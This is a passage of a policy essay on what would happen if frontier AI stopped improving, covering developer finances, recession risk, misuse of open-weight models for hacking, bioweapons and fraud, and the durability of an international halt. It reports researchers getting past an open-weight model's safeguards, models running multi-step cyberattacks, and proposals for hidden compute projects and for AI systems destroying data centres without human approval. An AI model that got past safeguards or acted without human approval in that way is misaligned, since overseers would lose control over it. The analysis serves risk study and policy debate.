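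The most doubtful assumption is that Anthropic could stop paying for compute it no longer needed. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, or about $17.5 billion a quarter, nearly twice what it spent on compute in the third quarter. It could try to resell the surplus, but if frontier AI stopped improving, its rivals would be trying to do the same.

Anthropic could probably pay its bills for several years. Suppose its annual revenue stayed at the $80 billion that Sacra estimates for October, and it met all its commitments and spent $17 billion a year on everything else. By the end of 2030 it would have spent about $180 billion more than it earned. The share sale raised its cash and short-term investments from $132 billion to about $213 billion, which would cover the shortfall. If revenue fell by half instead, the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

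Shareholders could therefore lose most of their money even if the company survived, because a company stuck at $80 billion of revenue is worth much less than one on its way to $400 billion. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the commitments will pay off only if annual revenue grows to hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI would find it harder to break even. Its third-quarter figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion, and it would have to cut more than half of them if revenue stayed the same. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show $34 billion of costs. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, mainly for compute. Ending training would reduce the compute bill, but perhaps not by enough.

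Developers would see these savings soonest under a ban on training. When the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies saved money they had spent mostly on taking customers from one another. A training ban could do the same for AI developers. If progress instead hit a technical ceiling, each developer would be afraid to stop its research first, since a rival might find a way forward. Developers could then spend heavily on research for years while prices fell, which would be the worst combination for their investors.

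### From a crash to a recession

AI companies make up so much of the stock market that their losses would also affect people who never chose to invest in AI. Michael Cembalest of the bank J.P. Morgan calculated in September 2025 that, since ChatGPT's release, AI-related shares had produced 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A month later Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She expected them to cut their spending enough to reduce economic growth by about two percentage points.

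Construction would shrink too. Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although they were 4% of the economy. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half of that growth. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so the boost would disappear even if spending just levelled off. If the four largest investors halved their spending, the direct loss would be about $365 billion, a little over 1% of American output. The effect on the United States would be smaller, because many of the chips come from Asia and some of the data centres are abroad.

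Together, these effects would probably cause a recession. Whether they caused a financial crisis would depend on who had lent the money. Losses make shareholders poorer, but they can make a bank fail and stop lending to everyone else. That is why the collapse in American house prices did far more damage after 2007 than the dot-com crash had. The Bank of England counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026 by early autumn (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). American households owed more than $10 trillion on their mortgages in 2007. AI debt is still much smaller, but several more years of borrowing at this pace would narrow the gap.

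In November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. Its Financial Policy Committee was concerned that trouble in energy, government debt and AI financing could come at the same time, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The committee was also planning to lower some minimum capital requirements for banks, which suggests it did not expect them to fail soon. In April, Barhoumi and colleagues at the IMF warned that share prices could adjust to the promise of AI before the gains arrived.

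AI companies' dealings with one another could spread the losses. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, under a commitment worth at least $121 billion. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity under an agreement through May 2029 (Quartz, 2026). If one large developer failed, its suppliers would lose a customer and perhaps an investment.

Governments might get some relief from lower interest rates. Barhoumi and colleagues explain that if investors expect AI to make everyone richer, real interest rates can rise before the growth arrives, which makes public debt harder to service. A stop would reverse that rise. The relief might be modest, though, because the researchers found little sign that investors had priced in extremely rapid growth.

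### Railways, fibre and chips

In earlier investment booms, many investors lost their money, but the public kept the infrastructure those investors had funded. British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament approved, but the network roughly tripled during the decade, and trains still run on some of those routes.

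American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after 1996. They borrowed much of the money and spent a good deal of it on fibre-optic cable. Demand grew more slowly than they expected, while better equipment let each fibre carry more data. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $22 billion of listed assets. A Singaporean company later bought a controlling stake for $250 million. By some estimates, 85% of American fibre capacity was still unused in 2005. The cheap capacity helped make online video affordable a few years later.

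A fibre-optic cable can last for decades, but AI chips have much shorter lives. Matsuoka writes off their cost over four years, and few of those installed in 2026 will still be running in 2040. The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would last, but they account for a smaller part of the cost. A crash in 2028 could make inference cheap in the early 2030s, but somebody would have to buy new chips to keep it cheap for the rest of the decade.

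A crash might also let owners keep their chips running for longer. They replace working chips partly because sites are short of electricity and newer chips do more with each watt. If demand collapsed, sites would have power to spare.

### Would a crash slow adoption?

Bankruptcies would quickly cut the cost of inference, which would matter most for work that nobody checks. Hardware accounts for about 86% of the cost of inference on a new chip, so a buyer who got the chips for a fifth of their original price could provide the same inference for about 31% of the original cost.

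A recession would slow the adoption of AI at first. Firms need money and staff time to reorganise work around AI, and both are scarce when sales are falling. Developers short of cash would probably restrict free versions, and many start-ups that adapt models to particular trades would close. Banks might also refuse to lend to anyone with AI in their business plan, including firms that only wanted to use it.

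The history of the internet suggests that the delay would be short. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and about two thirds in 2005, despite the dot-com crash, and productivity kept growing quickly. Recessions can also speed up automation. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found in 2018 that employers in the American cities hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession asked for more skills from new hires and invested more in computers than employers elsewhere. A firm that has to cut costs has a stronger reason to try replacing a department with software.

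If much of the adoption of AI happened during one recession, it would spread faster, but people would lose their jobs just when few other employers were hiring. The gentle rise in unemployment projected for frozen 2026 models assumes that adoption takes 13 years.

Long-run prices would depend on who bought the equipment. After the telecommunications bust, a few large companies bought many of the weaker ones, including the two biggest American long-distance carriers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the cash to buy up data centres in the same way. Open-weight models would limit what these companies could charge for AI models, but the companies could still keep the price of computing capacity well above its cost if no one else owned enough chips to compete.

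## Crime, security and trust when everyone has frontier-level models

Criminals would also have access to the open-weight models that would limit what AI companies can charge. While frontier AI keeps improving, the most dangerous abilities appear first in models whose developers can see who is using them, and reach everyone else some months later. If it stopped improving, those developers would soon lose this head start.

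### How soon open-weight models would catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores. The leader, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general capability index, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the gap, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

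The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI measured it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

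If research hit a technical ceiling, open-weight developers could match the last frontier models within about seven months at their present pace. They might slow down without better models to learn from. But even if catching up took five times as long, everyone would have frontier-level cyber abilities by the end of 2029 if progress stopped in December 2026.

Developers of closed models can monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in hacking, surveillance, fraud and biology. Nobody can apply these controls to a model that runs on a criminal's own computer. Open-weight developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,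 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open-weight models.

A ban on training would preserve the gap, so controlling access to the best models would still be useful. However, the companies would have to keep the same model files secret until 2040. A stolen model normally goes out of date within a year or so. If nobody could build a better one, it would be as useful to a thief in 2035 as in 2027, and a single leak would permanently end the companies' control.

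### Cyberattacks

Models in 2026 can look for flaws in software, work out how to exploit them and carry out many steps of an attack without human help. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, released in August, can do this too.

Open-weight models still fail at most complete attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 multi-stage simulations at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. No staff defend these simulated networks, so well-defended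 real networks should be harder to attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

Cheaper inference would make the same models more dangerous. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker who can't afford the larger token budget in 2026 will be able to afford it later, even if the model never changes.

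Criminals and spies already use AI in attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code against about thirty companies and government agencies, a few of which they broke into. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A year later it warned that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, according to the broadcaster WDBO. Both accounts come from the company that sells the product, and they cover only the misuse it caught.

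Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

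Publishing a fix can even help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the delay between when Firefox's makers publish a fix and when users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. On the price paths given earlier, the same work would cost $9 or 38 cents by the end of 2040. Software makers could respond by shortening the delay, which requires no new technology.

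### Biological misuse

Most people who might want to cause an epidemic don't know how, and researchers disagree about how much AI changes that. The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for a difficult piece of virology. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group probably got somewhat further through the individual steps.

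This is only moderately reassuring about the models of 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 participants in the AI group had planned the lab work correctly. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, partly because the models had given them wrong advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so inexperience at the bench may have been a smaller obstacle than the trial suggested. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes found in that advice.

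*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory work to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' inexperience in the lab.

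Nobody has shown that AI has helped anyone build a biological weapon. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported five cases of work with Claude that could have aided weapons development. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, but it did not claim the users meant harm.

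AI can give advice but not materials, which governments can still control. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This works only if nearly all suppliers take part, but Britain's October 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic's blocking was also voluntary, and finds gaps in both American DNA screening and federal rules on risky research. Other defences work after an attack has begun. Hospitals and sewage monitoring can detect an outbreak early, and better ventilation slows the spread of any airborne disease.

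### Fraud and fabricated media

Fraud depends least on further improvement in AI, because current models already write fluently in most widely spoken languages and imitate voices well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got messages written entirely by AI, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic message. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the other participants.

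Falling prices matter more for fraud than for most crimes. If an attempt costs $c$ and a successful one brings in $V$, it pays whenever the chance of success is above

$$p = \frac{c}{V}$$

Suppose a long, personalised conversation costs $1 in inference and a victim loses $2,000 on average. The fraud breaks even if one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If the price of inference fell 111-fold, one in 222,000 would be enough. People who are now too poor or too suspicious to be worth a fraudster's time would start receiving carefully written messages.

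But inference is only part of a fraudster's costs. Fraudsters also need an account to receive the stolen money, so banks can hold unusual payments for a day or check that the account belongs to the person named. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, so they have a strong reason to do this. Companies can also require staff to confirm large payments by calling a number they already have, which, like the banks' checks, doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a voice is fake.

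Few fabricated pictures and recordings persuade many people, because audiences have limited attention and cheap production doesn't increase it. But once everyone knows that a convincing fake costs almost nothing, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". Camera makers and newspapers can attach digital signatures that show where a picture came from, which helps honest sources prove their material is genuine. Signatures can't expose fakes, though, and most genuine recordings by bystanders may still lack them in 2040.

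If the models that make images and voices also stopped improving, developers could train detection software on models that no longer change. Detection probably still wouldn't be enough, because forgers would have copies of the same open-weight models and could adjust them until the detectors failed. Courts and newsrooms would do better to rely on witnesses and documents, as they did before photography, and to check where a recording came from and who has handled it.

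### Would a stop favour defenders?

While models keep improving, every new one may find flaws that the last one missed. A frozen model can find only a limited number in any given program. Suppose it can find $N$ flaws in total, and one full search finds each of them with probability $q$. If the searches are independent, the number left after $k$ of them is on average

$$N(1-q)^k$$

With 200 flaws and $q = 0.5$, a software maker that searches ten times before release and fixes everything it finds leaves about 0.2 flaws for attackers using the same model. If it searches only once, it leaves 100. Cheap inference therefore helps whoever searches first, and the maker can search before anyone else has the code. In practice, copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws and better scaffolding will find some new ones, so the number of remaining flaws would fall more slowly than this. Cheap inference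 still favours defenders of new, well-maintained software.

If progress stopped, institutions would also have a known threat to prepare for. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, who now get a few months before the next set of abilities arrives. After a stop, no new set would follow the last one. A health ministry could write DNA-screening rules in 2028, see how people got around them and correct them in 2031, without having to guess what a model two generations later could do.

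Old systems are the main weakness in this argument. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Hospitals, factories and water companies use equipment that nobody can update without shutting it down, and some of the manufacturers no longer exist. AI could rewrite much old software, but somebody would still have to install it and check that the machine is safe to use. Large companies would probably be much safer in 2035 than in 2026, while small towns and clinics, especially in poor countries, might be less safe.

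Attackers also need to succeed only occasionally. If an automated attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working against each target, attacking a million targets should produce about ten successes. Lower prices let small gangs afford this. Defenders then face a steady rate of damage, which they can handle with insurance and backups unless an attack hits a power grid or payment system that everyone else depends on.

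Biology is the hardest case for defenders. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that misuse by small groups is mostly manageable except for bioweapons, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders. A company can send a software fix to every customer in a day, but the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months to reach approval and much longer to reach most people. Even a constant yearly risk accumulates over time. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one in 14 years would be about 7%, and at 1% a year it would be about 13%.

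No one knows the annual risk of a human-caused outbreak. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that such outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found novices five times as successful with AI as without it. If AI stopped improving, that multiplier would not grow, but the risk would not fall either. Reducing it would take screening and faster vaccines, and governments might lose interest in funding them after several years without an outbreak.

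Stopping AI progress also cannot undo discoveries that AI has already made. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, the problem would remain even if every model disappeared. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods, but other researchers now know that such weaknesses exist. If open-weight models eventually matched the unreleased ones, many people could repeat the search.

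The defence in this case already exists. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Everyone else has to switch too, including the owners of devices that rarely get updates. If the weaknesses allow anyone to read encrypted messages, switching will not protect messages that someone has already copied.

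A halt in AI progress seems to favour defenders in software and payments, where they can update their systems many times before 2040. Biology may still favour attackers, and one successful attack could outweigh all the gains elsewhere.

### Public trust and the political reaction

Americans were already wary of AI in 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found this pattern in all of them. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Across 32 countries, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people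 in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

If frontier AI stopped improving, some of people's worries would ease, especially the fear of superhuman AI. People might still feel that AI is moving too fast, because most of them notice it when it reaches their workplace or phone, and it would keep spreading to both for years after training ended. Someone whose mother lost her savings to a cloned voice in 2031 would not be much comforted to learn that the model was five years old.

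Distrust could slow the spread of useful AI as well as harmful AI. Patients might refuse advice from a clinic's model, and voters who have already rejected data centres could block more. Countries where people are more enthusiastic about AI would then adopt frozen models sooner and gain more from them.

A single terrible event could change policy faster than years of fraud. After the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, the US Congress took less than seven weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. Elections and courts continued, so this would count as institutions absorbing a shock, though with a lasting loss of privacy. An epidemic that investigators traced to an AI-assisted attacker would probably produce much stronger demands for government action.

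Governments would find it hard to meet those demands by regulating AI companies. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers certain closed models but so far no open-weight ones. Even a strict ban on publishing models would not remove the copies people already have. To stop people using those, a government would have to control who can buy powerful chips or monitor what they run on them. Officials in countries with weak courts could easily turn such powers against journalists and political opponents.

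## Whether the stop would last until 2040

How long the stop would last depends on whether a technical limit, a funding shortage or an agreement to halt caused it. If the models started improving again in 2034, everything people had built around the old ones, from DNA-screening rules to degree courses, would lose value.

### Earlier AI winters

AI research has stalled before. Histories of the field usually describe two "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. The first began around 1974, after the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had fallen short of what was promised and the American military cut its grants. It ended around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The market for these collapsed in 1987, and the second winter lasted until about 1993. A stop that began in 2030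 and lasted as long as either winter would be over by 2037.

Neural networks, the technology behind today's models, went through longer gaps. Interest in them fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. It recovered only in 1986, when researchers popularised a better way to train them, and faded again in the 1990s. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its creators trained it in about six days on two graphics cards meant for video games. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but it needed more computing power and more labelled pictures than anyone had in that decade.

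A funding drought could end in the same way, and it is the least durable kind of stop. Suppose that in 2030 investors refuse to pay $500 billion for a training system. If the price of compute keeps falling 1.4-fold each year, an equally powerful system will cost $50 billion after about seven years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If both trends continued, the wait would be less than two years.

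The AI winters may be a poor guide to the length of a future stop. There were only two, and both were collapses in funding rather than capability. Chess programs kept improving through both, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. AI companies now have more than a billion users and tens of billions of dollars in revenue, which would keep far more research going through a crash. But a researcher in 1985 could test a new idea on a university computer, while an idea for frontier models may need a trial that only a few companies can afford. If those companies stop funding such trials, a good idea could go unproven for years.

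Technical ceilings are the hardest to predict. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that researchers had got past every barrier that sceptics named for deep learning within a couple of years. Those barriers were only predicted, though, and a real ceiling would by definition be harder to get past. Sudden leaps are uncommon but do happen. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a low base rate for radical new designs that work with far less compute than the frontier uses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, which amounts to two years of ordinary progress. They warn that the next such invention could come with little notice.

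### What accumulates during a stop

Suppose developers stop training new models in 2030. Customers still want inference, so factories keep making chips and engineers keep improving them. At 1.4 times a year, the compute that a fixed budget buys grows after $n$ years by a factor of

$$1.4^{\,n}$$

which is about 29 after ten years. Researchers also go on thinking, so they build up a stock of ideas that nobody has tried at full scale.

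When the stop ends, developers can move existing data centres from serving customers to training, without waiting for new ones. On the same budget, the first new model can use 29 times as much compute as the last old one, not counting any gain from better algorithms. When training compute was growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, an increase of that size took 2.7 years. The new model can then help design its successor, again with far more compute than researchers had before the stop.

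Kokotajlo estimates that developers who restarted after a failed agreement would have 10 or even 100 times as much compute. Cheaper hardware alone would take about seven years to provide a tenfold increase and nearly fourteen to provide a hundredfold one.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what this could do to the speed of progress. The title compares stored-up compute to firewood stacked inside a city while a fire waits at the gates. The post uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With $X$ times as much compute, the speed-up is then

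$$5^{\log_{10} X} \approx X^{0.7}$$

The table applies this to stops of different lengths.

| Length of stop | Compute from the same budget | Adding slow progress in algorithms | Time for what would have been a year of explosive progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.4 times | 9 times | 16 weeks |
| 10 years | 29 times | 87 times | 5 weeks |
| 14 years | 111 times | 520 times | 2 weeks |

The last column counts only hardware gains. The third column also assumes that algorithms improve at a tenth of their recent pace. This assumption is based on a claim in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and so might disappear if nobody trained large models. Ten years of research would then yield a threefold gain, which recently took one year. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, they would contribute a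 factor of 59,000 in ten years and make the hardware gains almost irrelevant.

Compute would accumulate much faster than this under Plan A, because the plan encourages new data centres. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A year of explosive progress would take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Kokotajlo's own example is milder. A company that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

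Nobody has tested the fivefold figure, and it applies only once AI can do most AI research by itself. Experiments that take a fixed time, or a shortage of good ideas, would slow a restart. How well the figure fits also depends on which of the three kinds of stop occurs. In a funding drought, developers use extra compute as soon as they can afford it, so little accumulates. After a ceiling or a ban, almost all the extra compute accumulates, and the first new model could be a very large improvement over the last one.

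Accumulated compute can also help to end a halt. If a single project could reach superintelligence within a week, Forethought argues, each government would be tempted to go first for fear that another would. Each year, more companies and countries could also afford to try. A failed halt that makes progress faster adds little risk if disaster was 99% likely anyway, but it could make things much worse if the risk was 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual.

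### Could frozen models find the next method?

Frozen models could still do research. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code the company added to its software. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR attached substantial uncertainty to that number. Shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

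AI research suits these models better than most jobs do. Kokotajlo argues in his 80,000 Hours interview that the models' need for so many examples matters less in AI research, because a company can generate huge amounts of data. Falling prices would also let a laboratory run many more copies each year. If all these copies kept doing research, the stop would be quite unlike the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s, when discouraged people left the field.

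Sceptics doubt that such a workforce can drive its own progress. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple feedback model shows what this could mean. If each improvement leads to further improvement $g$ times as large, the total from one initial improvement is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

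The process runs away only if $g$ reaches 1. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to run away has a $g$ of 0.1 to 0.2, and adds only 11–25% to any improvement people start. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, gives a practical reason for the loop to be weak. As a laboratory adds agents and compute, the agents repeat one another's work and lose more effort to friction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the time between one generation of AI and the next. Growth can race towards infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord finds this harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

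These are arguments against an explosion, but a single discovery could end a technical ceiling even without an explosion. Suppose human researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a way past the ceiling. Over ten years, their chance of succeeding at least once is 40%. If frozen models double the yearly chance to 10%, the ten-year chance rises to 65%.

However, if AI progress had hit a ceiling by 2030, researchers would already have tried and failed to get past it with the best models. That failure would be evidence that these models cannot easily find the next method. Cheaper inference would allow more attempts, but copies of one model share blind spots. The doubling in the example may therefore be an overestimate.

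Frozen models are a greater threat to a ban than to a stop caused by a lack of promising ideas, because a ban leaves such ideas untried. Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before AI can automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because existing models could keep designing algorithms that need less compute. This would require more intrusive inspections than their draft treaty contains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the spread of AI able to help with AI research makes a pause harder to coordinate, because more groups can work at the frontier. If everyone had cheap access to a good AI researcher, there could be a great many such groups.

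They would still need chips to test their ideas, but chips are getting cheaper too. The draft treaty would require any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of compute keeps falling by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same capacity will cost about $3,200 in 2040. Inspectors could keep track of a few thousand large data centres, but probably not of every $3,200 machine.

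### Ways to keep a halt from collapsing

Kokotajlo would address the restart problem by making progress reversible. If the agreement failed, governments would destroy the data centres they had built since it began, returning compute to roughly its earlier level. Under Plan A, new American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. The two countries could also build new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could seize them with less risk of a world war.

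Forethought doubts that governments would notice a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to respond. A country that punished a cheat would lose its own data centres in return, so the threat of retaliation would deter enforcement, just as it deters the use of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down if they thought the danger was modest, but thinks the world would still have gained several years of caution. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, which would remove the risk of hesitation but create the risk of a catastrophic false alarm.

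On LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project describes in detail how each side could watch and punish the other, but hardly says how they would make decisions together. If AI were cheap, hospitals, schools and most offices might also depend by 2040 on the data centres that governments had promised to destroy. The threat would then be least credible when accumulated compute made it most necessary.

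One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a more drastic remedy, which is to destroy many existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. The argument is that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas, and that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another agreement if the first broke down.

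The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a government a much larger advantage in a world that had given up advanced computing. If its researchers also made algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient, it might come within a few years of automating AI research. The proposer answered that chips probably wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that a superintelligence with few robots or data centres would struggle to take over unnoticed.

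Investors would object to both plans. The same participant guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as dismantling the industry would. Dismantling would make the stop more durable, but it would also end the cheap access this scenario assumes, because without replacement chips, inference would become scarce again within several years.

Improvements in algorithms would eventually undermine any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and to monitor those above $10^{22}$. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after a little over four years a run of $10^{22}$ operations could match what a run of $10^{24}$ achieves now. They therefore want to restrict research too, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. That small number is less reassuring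 if AI models can do the research too. Inspectors can interview a scientist about recent work, but it is harder to keep track of millions of copies of a model.

LessWrong users disagreed about such restrictions. One commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods and argued that most advances had come from researchers freely sharing their work. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Its own plan requires companies to publish their research, partly because they have less reason to pay for discoveries they cannot keep secret. Critics answered that companies would still benefit from being first, and that researchers like to publish. One critic imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to find out whether a vague Indian paper concealed a dangerous advance while everyone else copied the method, and doubted that such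 a system could slow progress more than twofold.

Forethought would reverse Plan A's priorities, at least at first, by freezing the supply of compute and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later if that went badly, but few would agree to tear down ones they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Forethought's proposal would also end the stop, since the best models would keep improving.

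All of these remedies need inspectors who can find the chips and check how data centres use them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a government might hide 1.5% of compute, and reports an estimate that a secret project using that much would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. By that estimate, a secret project that started when a halt began in 2030 would become dangerous soon after 2040.

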